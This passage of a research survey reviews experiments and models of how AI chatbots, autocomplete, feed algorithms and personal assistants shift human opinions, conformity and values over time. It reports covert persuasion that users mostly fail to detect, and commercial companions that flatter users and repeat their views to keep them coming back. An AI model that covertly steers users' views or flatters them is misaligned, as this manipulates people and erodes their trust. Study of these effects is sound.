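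The participants may not have held these views firmly either. Teng and colleagues chose the scenarios after a pilot study in which 42 other people rated their confidence in their judgments. Average confidence was below the midpoint of the scale for six of the eight scenarios. Choosing cases that people are unsure about suits an experiment on persuasion because it leaves room for change in both directions, but it means we can learn little from the result about firmly held views.

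A rating of one manager's conduct is a judgement about a particular case, not a value, despite the paper's title. A person who became more tolerant of the manager might have become more tolerant of favouritism in general, or might simply have accepted a point about that office. The same participants often became stricter about one scenario and more lenient about another, which looks more like separate changes of opinion than a change in a general standard. The conversations also shifted their views on punishment slightly at first, but overall this effect had vanished two weeks later.

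Teng and colleagues conclude that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them, because participants rated the two chatbots as equally likeable and convincing. This evidence is indirect, since people can notice that someone is arguing a case and still like them. Teng and colleagues also suggest that persuasion by AI may last longer than influence from other people, citing earlier research in which conformity to others' opinions faded within three days. But that research did not involve five minutes of tailored argument, so a fair comparison would need a human to argue the same case for the same length of time.

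### Suggestions while typing

Autocomplete can favour one side of an issue through the words it suggests as someone writes, which is less visible than a chatbot arguing for that side. Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and five colleagues tested its influence on 2,582 people and published the results in *Science Advances* in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*.

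In the first experiment described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in schools. Some wrote without help. Others could accept AI suggestions of about 24 words, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments, then wrote without suggestions. On a five-point scale, those who had written with the AI ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who had written without help. The list of arguments had a weaker effect.

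So writing with the AI seems to have an effect beyond that of the arguments themselves. People may infer what they think from what they have just written, or adjust their opinions to match it. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not establish which explanation is right. Even the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggestions shifted, which complicates both explanations. However, these people chose not to accept the suggestions, and the first experiment did not measure anyone's opinion beforehand, so they may have differed from the unaided writers from the start.

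The second experiment dealt with part of that problem by recording the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote. They wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with criminal convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. Again, people who wrote with the AI moved towards its position, while those who wrote without it did not. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they started and told others immediately afterwards. Neither made a difference, as Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American in *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

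Most participants had not spotted the bias. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of those who used the AI called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. Warning participants didn't help, perhaps because they knew in general that the tool was slanted but couldn't tell which of their own sentences it had influenced. Similarly, nearly all the Swedish eight-year-olds knew that the AI could be wrong and still preferred to ask it. A notice that chatbots make mistakes is unlikely to protect either group much.

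A half-point shift is large. If answers had a standard deviation of 1.25 points, which would be typical of such a scale, the shift would be 0.4 standard deviations, at least twice the effect of the Chinese politics textbook on most attitudes. But the textbook's effect was still present at university, while Williams-Ceci and colleagues questioned people right after they finished typing. They did not check whether the shift lasted, and most of it could have faded within days.

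AI can influence people's behaviour as well as their opinions. Children of the Digital Age describes an October 2026 paper called *AI Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, in which 14,779 British adults talked to an AI for an average of about seven minutes. The researchers then recorded real decisions, including whether people signed genuine petitions. Signing a petition takes more commitment than answering a survey, but a person can sign one without becoming more political.

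### Changing what people see

AI can also influence people by choosing which posts they see. Experiments on social media feeds have an advantage over those on chatbots and autocomplete, because participants go about their normal lives for weeks or months and still hear from other people.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2026) wrote a browser extension that changed what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 American election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' usual rankings or to one of five alternatives that used AI models to select posts. One promoted posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning and demoted insults and outrage. Another replaced political posts with ones an AI judged valuable to both Republicans and Democrats. A third added news from 95 outlets with a range of political leanings.

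Overall, the new feeds reduced affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other) by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap in warmth narrowed by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. The researchers found no effect on empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

An effect of 0.03 standard deviations would be too small to notice in any one person. But the gap between the parties has grown by an average of 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades, so the new feeds undid about two and a half years of growth. Because drift is usually slow, an influence that is tiny by the standards of psychology experiments can still be large compared with the drift already under way. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if the platforms themselves made such changes.

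The second feed experiment tested a ranking that X was already using. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks in 2023 with either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Neither party allegiance nor affective polarisation changed.

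Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. But the people who switched it off also differed from those who switched it on. Only a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed before the experiment, and people who deliberately avoid an algorithm may respond to it differently from those who never changed the setting.

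If the explanation is right, a chatbot could also have a lasting influence by changing which other people somebody listens to, even without persuading anyone directly. A companion that encouraged a lonely teenager to join a church youth group, or to stop talking to her aunt, would keep shaping her values long after she had deleted it. An experiment that took AI away from regular users and found no change would therefore not prove that the AI had never influenced them. Earlier experiments that replaced the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones, and found no effect on political attitudes, have the same weakness.

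### From a changed opinion to a changed value

In the experiments on chatbots and autocomplete, the researchers told the AI which views to promote. Everyday products have no such instructions for most topics, but they still have leanings, such as the individualism that Jeripity Venkata found in their advice. An accidental leaning probably influences people less than deliberate persuasion does, but it is present in every conversation on the subject.

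Commercial companions may also influence people in a different direction from the Hong Kong chatbot, which always argued against the participant's own view. Companies have good reason to make companions that agree with their users. The Transmitter describes experiments in which people trusted flattering chatbots more and were more likely to come back to them. People often called these chatbots objective, even when the chatbots only repeated the user's own opinions. Conversation length may matter too. Children of the Digital Age reports that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, tested ten AI systems with prompts involving antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants, in conversations of up to ten prompts. The institute rated about one in thirty replies from mainstream systems as high risk. Harmful replies became more likely as conversations went on, and companions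 did worse than general assistants.

Agreement of this kind would move people further in the direction they already lean, so they might grow further apart while the average stayed the same. But the Hong Kong chatbot brought people's ratings closer together. An experiment with a persuasive chatbot may therefore be a poor guide to both the size and the direction of a companion's influence.

Another gap is that the people whose opinions changed were adults, while the evidence that children like to ask AI about other people comes from six- and eight-year-olds whose opinions nobody tracked. Kiley and Vaisey found that lasting changes of view were somewhat more common among younger Americans, so children might keep more of what an AI tells them. But young children also have fewer opinions for an AI to change, and parents, teachers and friends have ten more years to influence an eight-year-old before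 adulthood.

Attitudes towards specific issues, such as fracking and standardised tests, differ from values, and people can change them when they learn something new. The more general dispositions in these studies hardly moved. On X, opinions about current events shifted but party allegiance did not, and the Chinese textbook left general trust unchanged. General dispositions may be harder to change, or they may change too slowly to show up in seven weeks or three years. Until this is clearer, it would be a mistake to treat a half-point shift in attitudes towards fracking as equivalent to a half-point shift in values on Schwartz's scale.

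Many small changes of opinion could still add up to a change of values. One explanation of the autocomplete results is that people infer what they believe from what they write. If so, a teenager whose phone keeps suggesting brisk replies to her grandmother might eventually decide that she isn't deferential. This is speculation, because the autocomplete experiments covered only one essay per person.

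Competing influences probably explain some of the difference between the results in the laboratory and in everyday life. The half-point shift occurred in people writing alone with an AI. In the feed experiments, people still had their usual friends, newspapers and television, and the effects were between 0.03 and 0.12 standard deviations. The comparison is imperfect because reordering posts is also a milder intervention than writing somebody's sentences. An AI tutor used in a classroom would compete with the teacher, while an assistant that a child consults alone at night has less competition at that moment. If the parents don't know about the conversation, they may never respond to what the assistant said.

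The biggest gap is in evidence about long-term effects. The autocomplete experiments measured opinions within minutes, the Hong Kong study stopped after about two weeks, and the longest feed experiment lasted six months. None of them followed pupils through a school year with an AI tutor or teenagers through a friendship with an AI companion. Teng and colleagues cite a longitudinal randomised study of extended chatbot use, but it examined psychosocial effects rather than morality. Brookings' *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* says that the evidence on young children is only beginning to answer parents' and carers' questions.

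A simple calculation shows why length matters. Suppose a girl talks to a companion once a week, and each conversation closes 5% of the remaining gap between her view and the companion's. If half of her total shift wears off before the next conversation, her view will never move more than about 10% of the way to the companion's. If only a twentieth wears off, she will settle about halfway. If nothing wears off, she will end up holding the companion's view. The first conversation has the same effect in all three cases, so a single-session experiment can't distinguish them.

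Existing results differ on whether these effects accumulate. Teng and colleagues found no sign of fading after two weeks, which would favour accumulation, but the feed experiments tentatively suggest the opposite. An earlier team led by Piccardi demoted hostile political posts on X for ten days and narrowed the gap in feelings between the parties by 2.1 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this with their own result, a narrowing of 1.5 degrees after six months of different changes to the feed.

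## Conformist bias: how AI could strengthen or weaken the pull of the majority

The experiments on chatbots and autocomplete paired one person with one AI. In everyday life, people also notice how many others hold a view. If most of a girl's classmates think grandparents should have no say in whom their grandchildren date, she may come to agree for that reason alone. Her effect on drift depends on whether her likelihood of agreeing is proportional to the size of the majority or higher, and on whether an AI makes the majority seem larger than it is.

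### More than its share

Suppose 60% of people hold a view. A learner who copies a random person has a 60% chance of adopting it, and if everyone learns this way, the majority stays at about 60%. Conformist bias is a tendency to adopt the majority's view with a probability higher than its share, which here means more than 60%. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* (Kunst and Mesoudi, 2024) shows that even a weak bias eventually spreads the more common of two traits to 100% of the population.

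A person can also join the majority without any conformist bias, simply by meeting its views more often. If an app fills 80% of the girl's feed with the majority's posts and she copies one at random, she will probably copy the majority. *Copy-the-majority of instances or individuals?* draws a related distinction between counting the people who hold a view and counting the times a learner comes across it. If an AI repeats one opinion in twenty conversations, those are twenty instances from a single source.

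Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two founders of the study of cultural evolution, proposed the standard formula for conformist bias in 1985:

*p*′ = *p* + *D* *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)

Here *p* is the share of people who hold a view, *p*′ is the share in the next generation, and *D* is the strength of the bias, from 0 to 1. With a 60% majority and *D* = 0.3, the new share is 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.614, or 61.4%. The majority reaches 69% after five generations and passes 90% after thirteen. When *p* is below one half, the last factor is negative, so a minority view shrinks.

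The formula assumes that each learner looks at three random people. If *D* is 1, she always adopts the view that at least two of them hold, so she has a 64.8% chance of adopting a view held by 60% of the population. Even this strongest bias adds less than five percentage points, because at least two of the three people will hold the minority view more than a third of the time. *Conformity in mate choice* notes that people can be surprisingly good at spotting a slim majority, so they may respond to one more sharply than the formula allows.

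### Do people conform in this sense?

The most famous conformity experiments cannot show whether people have a conformist bias. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch had groups of actors give the same wrong answer about the length of a line, and many participants went along with them. But because the actors all agreed, a participant who copied one of them at random would also have given the group's answer. To detect conformist bias, researchers have to vary the size of the majority.

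Morgan, Rendell and colleagues (2011) did this in *The evolutionary basis of human social learning*, with 255 adults, nearly all of them students at St Andrews. In the first of four experiments, participants saw brief images of apples at two sites, chose the site they thought had more, and then saw the choices of four to twelve other people. They were more likely to switch to the majority's choice when the majority was more lopsided, when more people had chosen, and when they were unsure of their own answer. Unsure participants were wrong more often, so they tended to copy when copying would help.

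*The when and who of social learning and conformist transmission* (Muthukrishna, Morgan and Henrich, 2016) provides the strongest evidence that conformist bias is common. Seventy-four people in Vancouver, in groups of 5 to 11, picked the longest of several lines, saw one another's choices and picked again. The researchers classed 97% of them as conformist. In a second experiment with only two lines at a time, the figure was 85% or 91%, depending on the calculation.

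These percentages depend on how steeply a person's chance of choosing a line rose with its popularity, which differs slightly from the definition above. With two lines, if 80% of the others had picked one, a participant had only a 59% chance of switching to it according to the fitted curve, which is less than the majority's share. Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest that people were also relying on what they had seen for themselves, and the calculation leaves out those who had chosen the popular line from the start. With six lines, the same 80% made switching almost certain. Agreement on one option out of six is much less likely to be a coincidence, so experiments with only two options may underestimate the bias.

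Researchers have had trouble finding conformist bias outside the laboratory. At Edinburgh Zoo, a board invited visitors to answer questions on cards, in words or drawings. Claidière, Bowler and Whiten (2012) varied the share of written cards on display from none to all. *Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity* reports that the share of visitors who wrote rose roughly in line with the share of written cards on display, with no sign of a stronger response. Eriksson and Coultas (2009), in *Are people really conformist-biased?*, got results that fit the opposite tendency, in which minorities have more influence than is proportional to their numbers.

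Part of the disagreement probably comes from the tasks. Laboratory participants usually answer questions that have a right answer, earn money for getting it, and see an exact tally of other people's choices at no cost. Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures* that people rarely have such a tally in real life, and that the bias seems to disappear when they have other information to use. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reports that even in the laboratory, some participants don't conform, and people conform too little to maximize their earnings.

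People also adjust to whom they are watching. *What is the extent of a frequency-dependent social learning strategy space?* (Bellamy, McKay and colleagues, 2022) reports on games played by 302 people at a university in Pune, India. Some participants could learn only from others' choices, a hint about whether those others were playing the same version of the game, and a note on how far to trust the hint. They did especially well at conforming to people who were reliably in the same situation as themselves. This suggests that conformist bias is more a strategy people use when the majority is likely to know better than a fixed reflex.

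None of these experiments tested values. A girl deciding how far to defer to her grandfather can't check her answer as she could if she were picking the longest line, although she may gain from fitting in. Half of the players in Pune were in a comparable position, since they earned more if they made the same choice as a partner they couldn't talk to. It is reasonable to assume some conformist bias about values, but nobody has a good estimate of *D*.

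Acerbi and colleagues also warn that a population can look conformist when nobody in it has the bias. This happened in their simulations when, for example, 100 people all copied at random from the same five. Five people are more likely than 100 to agree by chance, so the majority view was copied out of proportion to its overall share. *Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves Are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission* (Smaldino, Aplin and Farine, 2018) defended the usual method, and Acerbi's team conceded some details in a reply the same year but stood by the warning. An AI that millions of people consult is an even smaller set of sources, so larger majorities after its arrival would not by themselves show that people had become more conformist.

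### An AI that exaggerates the majority

Suppose 60% of people hold one view and 40% hold another, and an AI states each view with a probability proportional to the square of its share. It then states the majority view 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16) = 69% of the time. If children give the AI a channel weight of 0.2 and otherwise copy people at random, the majority grows to 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.69, or 61.8%. That is slightly more than Boyd and Richerson's formula gives with *D* = 0.3, even though none of the children prefer the majority view. If the AI always states the majority view, the majority grows to 68%, a larger increase than the formula allows at any value of *D*.

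The same calculation shows how an AI could weaken a majority.

| How the AI answers | How often it states the 60% view | Majority after one generation |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to people's views | 60% | 60% |
| In proportion to the squares | 69% | 61.8% |
| Always with the majority | 100% | 68% |
| Equal time for both sides | 50% | 58% |
| Always with the minority | 0% | 48% |

Developers might give majority and minority views equal time because it seems fair, but this gives the minority view more exposure than its numbers would. Both equal time and exaggerating the majority affect which views the next generation adopts.

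Squaring is a realistic assumption in one respect, because language models can do it when they generate text. A model calculates a probability for each possible next word and then draws one by chance. A common setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likelier words. At a temperature of 1, the model uses the probabilities it has learned. At 0.5, it squares them and rescales them to add up to 100%, so a choice between two words at 60% and 40% becomes 69% and 31%. Near zero, it almost always picks the likeliest word, and at very high temperatures every word becomes about equally likely.

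In *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts*, Bentley, Vidiella and colleagues (2026) compare the effect of a language model's temperature setting with popularity bias in human culture. In their model of cultural change, people who know nothing about how useful the options are choose each one with a probability proportional to its popularity raised to a power *J*. If *J* is 1, they copy at random. If *J* is 2, the probability is proportional to the square of the option's popularity. Kunst and Mesoudi use the same expression for conformist bias. However, *J* acts on how common an option is among people, while temperature acts on what the model has learned to expect in a particular context.

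A model can therefore amplify a view that most people don't hold. If 60% of people hold a view but the model's training has left it with a probability of 45%, squaring reduces that to 40%, and the actual majority shrinks to 56%. This calculation is simplified, because temperature acts on one word at a time and stating a view usually takes more than one. Tuning can also change the odds of each answer far more than temperature does.

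Some evidence suggests that models can give the same answer almost every time, an extreme case of the narrow spread in their survey answers. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (Han, 2026) cites an experiment by Park and colleagues in which GPT-3.5, now an old model, answered several psychological survey tasks many times. On some tasks, its answers hardly varied, although people's did. Some of the answers changed sharply when the researchers reversed the order of the options, so the model's consistency did not reflect anything like a settled opinion.

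It is harder to tell whether popularity bias in AI is already making human culture more uniform. Bentley and colleagues searched for signs of this in millions of scientific abstracts posted online between 2010 and 2025. If AI made writers stick to popular words, we might expect the list of the most common words to change more slowly. Instead, the list changed faster after 2023, and vocabulary grew. The researchers also measured how steeply the number of new entries rises with the length of the list. The exponent describing this relationship is 0.86 under random copying, and higher values suggest conformity. It fell from 1.15 before 2023 to 0.97 afterwards, closer to random copying.

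The later figure rests on very few year-to-year comparisons. Scientists were also taking up new subjects, including language models, and new subjects bring new words regardless of what software people write with. The result counts against the simple view that AI quickly narrows everyone's vocabulary, but it provides little evidence about values.

### When people conform as well

If people have a conformist bias, it could protect a majority from an AI that disagrees with it. Suppose an AI always states the minority's view, and people learn from one another by Boyd and Richerson's formula with *D* = 0.3. The bias enlarges a majority most when the majority stands at 75%, by *D*/8, or 3.75% of its size, per generation. An AI with a weight above about 0.036 outweighs this gain, so the majority keeps shrinking. With a weight of 0.03, a majority that starts above roughly 65% settles at about 85%.

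Without conformist bias, any fixed weight would eventually eliminate the majority. Kunst and Mesoudi describe the same pattern for immigration, where conformity restores the local norm unless newcomers arrive fast enough to outnumber the people who hold it.

Conformist bias protects a majority only while it stays above half, and speeds its decline once it falls below. A society of conformists could therefore seem unaffected by an AI for a long time and then change quickly, so small early effects would be a poor guide to later change. Most of that later change would come from people copying one another.

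### Groups of robots and chatbots

People might count an AI as one more member of the group, rather than as a separate source with its own weight. Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) used Asch's method to test this with robots in *Children conform, adults resist*. Adults conformed to human peers but resisted the robots, while children aged seven to nine conformed to the robots.

The study predates today's chatbots, and robots in the same room may exert a pressure that text on a screen does not. It also tested simple visual judgments, and while it shows that children yield to a group of machines, it does not establish that they have a conformist bias towards them. Still, it is a reason not to assume that results from adults apply to children.

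Even the results from adults conflict. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes two robot versions of Asch's experiment. Brandstetter and colleagues found no significant conformity, while Salomons and colleagues did find it, using a different task. The quality of the interaction may also matter.

How people respond to several chatbots may depend on why they conform. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) distinguishes between conforming because others are probably right and conforming to be accepted. The wish for acceptance is generally weaker with machines, though it grows when robots look or behave more like people. Evidence is mixed on whether people conform to machines because they think the machines are probably right. In one earlier study, users treated AI as a search tool and did not consider an answer more reliable when several agents agreed on it.

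If five AI agents run on the same model, their agreement is little more evidence than one agent's answer. An eight-year-old who asks three apps whether she must obey her grandfather can't easily tell when the same model answered each time.

Newer experiments study judgments closer to values. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) applies Asch's method to moral decisions. In the part with a human majority, each participant joined a video call with six actors and answered third from last. The actors all gave the same scripted answers. Because the group was unanimous, it is again impossible to tell conformist bias from ordinary copying.

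*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) has a more useful design because it varies the share of AI agents in a group, from zero to 75%. Its 127 participants, recruited from Chinese universities, worked in these groups towards shared descriptions. In some groups the agents readily adopted other members' descriptions, and in others they stuck to their own. This design could reveal a tipping point, although only six people took part at the 75% level. The task also involved descriptions, which are easier to agree on than moral questions such as what children owe their parents.

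### Forces that work against the majority

An assistant that agrees with each user protects minority views. Suppose the assistant has a weight of 0.2 and repeats whatever its user already thinks. If people otherwise copy at random, a 60% majority stays at 60%. If they conform with *D* = 0.3, the assistant reduces the majority's gain from 1.4 to 1.2 percentage points.

The effect on one person could matter more than these figures suggest. A devout girl at a secular school may find it easier to keep her faith if an AI assistant tells her every evening that her reasons are good. But the assistant can only agree with a view she already has and reveals. A child who asks an open question will get the assistant's default answer, which may be an exaggerated version of the majority's. The same product could therefore push young children towards the majority view while helping adults resist it.

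Personalised systems can also split the audience, so that people conform to different majorities. Kunst and Mesoudi report that immigrants who live among more people from their own background move less towards the values of the wider society. A personalised feed could have a similar effect wherever people live.

Suppose 60% of people in a country hold a view, and the country divides into two equal audiences, with 80% support in one and 40% in the other. With *D* = 0.3, support rises to 82.9% in the first and falls to 38.6% in the second. National support barely changes, rising to 60.7%. If the two audiences never mix, each eventually becomes unanimous, with one supporting the view and the other opposing it. The same bias would have produced national agreement if everyone had seen the same people.

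Finally, people may avoid whatever they associate with AI. Han's example is the word "delve", which early GPT models strongly favoured. It became more common in human speech after ChatGPT's release, then less common in several types of podcast. The decline has at least two possible causes. Speakers may have begun to hear the word as machine-like, and later versions of the model used it much less at about the same time as the public learned to recognise it.

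People probably avoid AI-like values less than AI-like words, because they have to recognise something as AI-like before they can avoid it. Most people who wrote with a biased autocomplete thought its suggestions were balanced, and a leaning towards independence is harder to spot than an overused verb. Avoidance could still matter where a community defines itself against AI. Kunst and Mesoudi note that minorities sometimes keep their customs partly to show who they are, and rejecting the way of life a chatbot recommends could serve the same purpose.

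### Which force is winning?

Han distinguishes diffusion, in which something an AI favours becomes more common, from convergence, in which the alternatives become less common and variety shrinks. Diffusion can happen without convergence, so researchers would have to track the whole range of views, and track people who started in the minority separately from those who started in the majority.

| Dominant force | What researchers should see |
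|---|---|
| People's own conformist bias | People who never use AI also join majorities at more than the proportional rate, and respond to how many people hold a view rather than how often they hear it |
| AI that exaggerates the majority | Users join majorities faster than similar non-users, most of all on questions where the AI's answers are most one-sided |
| Assistants that agree with users | Users who start in the minority keep their views longer than non-users who start there |
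| Personalised systems that split the audience | Views grow more alike within each audience and further apart between audiences |
| Avoidance of AI-associated views | A view loses ground among people who recognise it as typical of AI, while the AI states it as often as before |

New model versions offer a natural test of whether AI influences people's views. Han predicts that when an update abruptly changes what a model favours, human usage should sometimes follow after a delay. If people's views shifted soon after the AI's answers did, on many questions and in the same direction, conformity among humans alone would be unlikely to explain it. In the case of "delve", the model and its reputation changed at the same time, which can spoil such a test.

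An experiment could avoid this by randomly assigning people to assistants that agree with them, answer in proportion to public opinion, or always give the majority view. It would need questions on which the real majority ranges from slim to overwhelming. It should also include children, since the robot study suggests they may respond differently from adults. Some of the children should get questions on which they have not yet formed a view, so that the assistant has no view of theirs to agree with.

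## Feedback between people and models: lock-in, lost variety and lasting change

The calculations so far assumed that an AI's position is fixed or lags behind the population's. In practice, developers keep training new models on what people write and prefer, so influence runs both ways. Suppose a chatbot is slightly less deferential to elders than most of its users. A boy asks it whether he must take the job his grandfather picked, and it encourages him to choose for himself. He comes to agree, argues for that view on a forum and gives a thumbs-up to replies that support it. The developer trains the next version on the posts and ratings of people like him, and his younger sister asks that version for advice. Its advice to her comes partly from people and partly from the old chatbot, through her brother.

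Developers already know one form of this problem, called model collapse, in which a model trained repeatedly on model-written text loses information about what people write. They can guard against it by filtering out AI-written text or by keeping older data. But text that people write themselves can still reflect AI's influence, and as *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out, clean training data can't make people's behaviour independent of AI again.

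This loop can settle rather than run out of control. Suppose that in each round people move a fraction *a* of the way towards the AI, and retraining moves the AI a fraction *b* of the way towards people. They will meet *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the way from people's starting position to the AI's. If *a* is 0.1 and the AI never learns from people, people eventually end up at the AI's starting position. If *b* is also 0.1, they go halfway, and if *b* is 0.9, they go only a tenth of the way. Retraining therefore limits how far an AI can move people. It also makes the shift permanent, because their positions now match and nothing in the loop moves people back. A researcher who compared the two at that point would find no gap, and so no sign that the AI had influenced anyone.

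An AI intermediary can create a feedback loop without any retraining. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) model this in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, where people adjust to the opinions they see others express, but an AI has altered what they see. Suppose everyone starts with the same opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. Each person gives 80% of the weight to what others seem to think and 20% to their own starting opinion, and the AI makes every message 0.05 more favourable to independence. Opinions then settle 0.2 higher, four times the size of the tilt, because the AI keeps tilting messages from people already influenced by earlier tilted messages. If people give others' apparent opinions 50% of the weight instead, the shift is 0.05.

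### When an echo counts as evidence

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that feedback can make a whole population certain of something false. Their model has one AI and *N* − 1 people, all estimating the same unknown number. In every round, each person takes a noisy measurement and averages it with their earlier ones to get a private estimate. Each person also merges this estimate with what the AI reports to form a combined belief. The AI merges people's combined beliefs and reports the result back to everyone.

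Every belief has a degree of certainty, and more certain beliefs count for more. Two trust weights discount this certainty, λ₁ for the AI's trust in each person and λ₂ for each person's trust in the AI. Each side mistakenly treats the other's belief as independent evidence, so a person who hears the AI agree doesn't allow for having helped to teach it.

Suppose 100 people use the AI and both weights are 0.12. If each person reports one unit of certainty, the AI adds up 100 × 0.12 = 12 units. Each person then discounts the AI's report to 12 × 0.12 = 1.44 units. Everyone's certainty comes back 44% larger, although nobody has measured anything new. After ten round trips, it would be 38 times its original size. With weights of 0.08, only 0.64 units come back, so the feedback shrinks with each round trip. The tipping point is (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1.

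At or below the tipping point, combined beliefs converge on the truth. Above it, they settle on a wrong number, and people grow ever more certain of it. New measurements add certainty at a modest rate, while the certainty that comes from repeating the first few grows exponentially, so later evidence soon counts for almost nothing. (The theorem as printed refers to the private estimate, but the proof in the appendix concerns the combined belief.) Private estimates converge on the truth in both cases because they average only a person's own measurements, so everyone would have the evidence needed to correct the mistake but would barely use it.

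The mistake might be tiny, however, because the theorem shows only that the group will not land exactly on the right number. In the example with weights of 0.12, the locked-in answer draws on about eleven rounds' worth of measurements from 100 people, or about 1,100 measurements, so its typical error is about 3% of the error in a single measurement if nobody started with a mistaken opinion. A mistake that most people shared at the start would be more dangerous, because averaging would not remove it and the loop would make everyone surer of it.

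### Values without a true answer

A value such as respect for elders has no true number behind it, or at least none that everyone would accept. The group's final belief therefore couldn't be called false, but its certainty would still grow, because that growth never depended on the true answer. If people's experiences of their own elders replaced the measurements, early opinions would still harden above the tipping point and later experience would lose its influence, which would be lock-in whether or not the winning value was a good one.

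The same equations imply a loss of variety even well below the tipping point. Suppose people's experiences point to different answers, because some have wise grandfathers and others have bullying ones. When (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ is below 1, each person's view moves that fraction of the way from his or her own experience towards the average. At 0.64, the differences between people's views shrink by 64%, though people aren't locked in, because later experience still affects what they think.

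All this assumes that people take other people's values as evidence about what their own should be. A girl who hears that most users would overrule their grandfathers has learned what is common, but she may not think it affects what she owes her own grandfather. If she gives it no weight, λ₂ is zero for her and the loop doesn't affect her.

The result depends even more on how trust changes with group size. If the trust weights stayed constant, a million users would pass the tipping point with weights barely above 0.001. But trust per person probably falls as a group grows. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, noting that a poll of 5 million people may sway a reader less than a private discussion with five friends. The table shows (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ under different rules for the AI's trust in each user, with people's trust in the AI fixed at 0.12.

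| The AI's trust in each user | 100 users | 10,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.12 | 1.44 | 144 |
| Falls with the square root of the number of users | 1.44 | 14.4 |
| Falls in proportion to the number of users | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| Equal shares that add up to 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

In the last row, the AI averages its users. It never becomes more certain than they are, so lock-in can't happen at any size, but people still lose 12% of what set them apart from each other. Which row best describes a real chatbot is an open question.

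*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models the same loop using averages. The weights that each person gives to other people and to the AI add up to 1, so nobody can keep growing more certain. Everyone ends up with the same belief, and the AI influences that belief by changing whose starting views count. Suppose a majority makes up two-thirds of the population and its members are four times as likely to be linked to one another as to anyone in the minority. Even without an AI, the majority has 75% of the influence on the final belief, because its members keep hearing their own opinions back. An AI that learns from current opinions reproduces this imbalance. If the majority supplies more than 80% of the training weight, the AI always makes the outcome less representative, and this effect grows as the groups become more separate.

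Giving the minority extra weight in training can help, but it overcorrects when the groups mix a lot and also makes things worse when they hardly mix. Developers rarely know how separate groups are or how much each relies on AI, so Acemoglu and colleagues looked for training weights that would help across a wide range of cases. They found some when the AI updates slowly enough, but practically none when it updates quickly, because it then keeps relearning opinions it has just shaped. Local systems, each trained on the people who know most about one topic, do better than having no AI, and replacing them with a single global system makes the result worse for at least one topic.

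The finding about whose views count applies to values as well as facts. But people in this model always end up agreeing, even without AI, so we can't use it to test whether AI reduces variety.

Some experimental evidence supports having several systems. Hodel (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, split a fixed body of training data among different numbers of language models and trained them on their own output for ten rounds. Performance held up better in the long run when the models were more varied, and the best degree of variety rose with the number of rounds. No people took part, so the experiment covers only the models' half of the feedback loop.

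### An assistant that remembers who you were

A personal AI assistant that has learned its user's past views creates a smaller loop with that one person. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a society in which everyone has such an assistant. The values that work best in this society keep changing and people gradually adapt, but each assistant pulls its user back towards the values it has on record.

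For one person and a steadily changing world, the delay in adapting is

delay = (1 + *α*/*λ*)/*w*

Here *w* is how quickly the person adapts, *α* is the strength of the assistant's pull and *λ* is how quickly the assistant updates its record. With the paper's default settings, someone without an assistant is 20 time steps behind, and someone with one is 40 behind. Quadrupling the pull raises the delay to 100 steps. With the default pull, an assistant that updates five times as fast cuts the delay to 24 steps.

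What Tomašev and colleagues call lock-in is, in these equations, a delay. People still change as fast as their world does, and if the world stops changing, they eventually catch up. But the delay can be very long. After a sudden, extreme change in one simulation, people under a weak pull recovered quickly, while those under a strong pull remained far from the new best values. They also kept using their assistants, because they judged an assistant by how well it matched them, and their assistants were out of date in the same way they were.

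The delay becomes a lasting slowdown if society's institutions follow people's values. If institutions respond to people as quickly as people adapt, society changes at half the speed that outside forces alone would produce when there are no assistants, and at one third when there are default assistants. So assistants that only reflect their users could slow drift for everybody.

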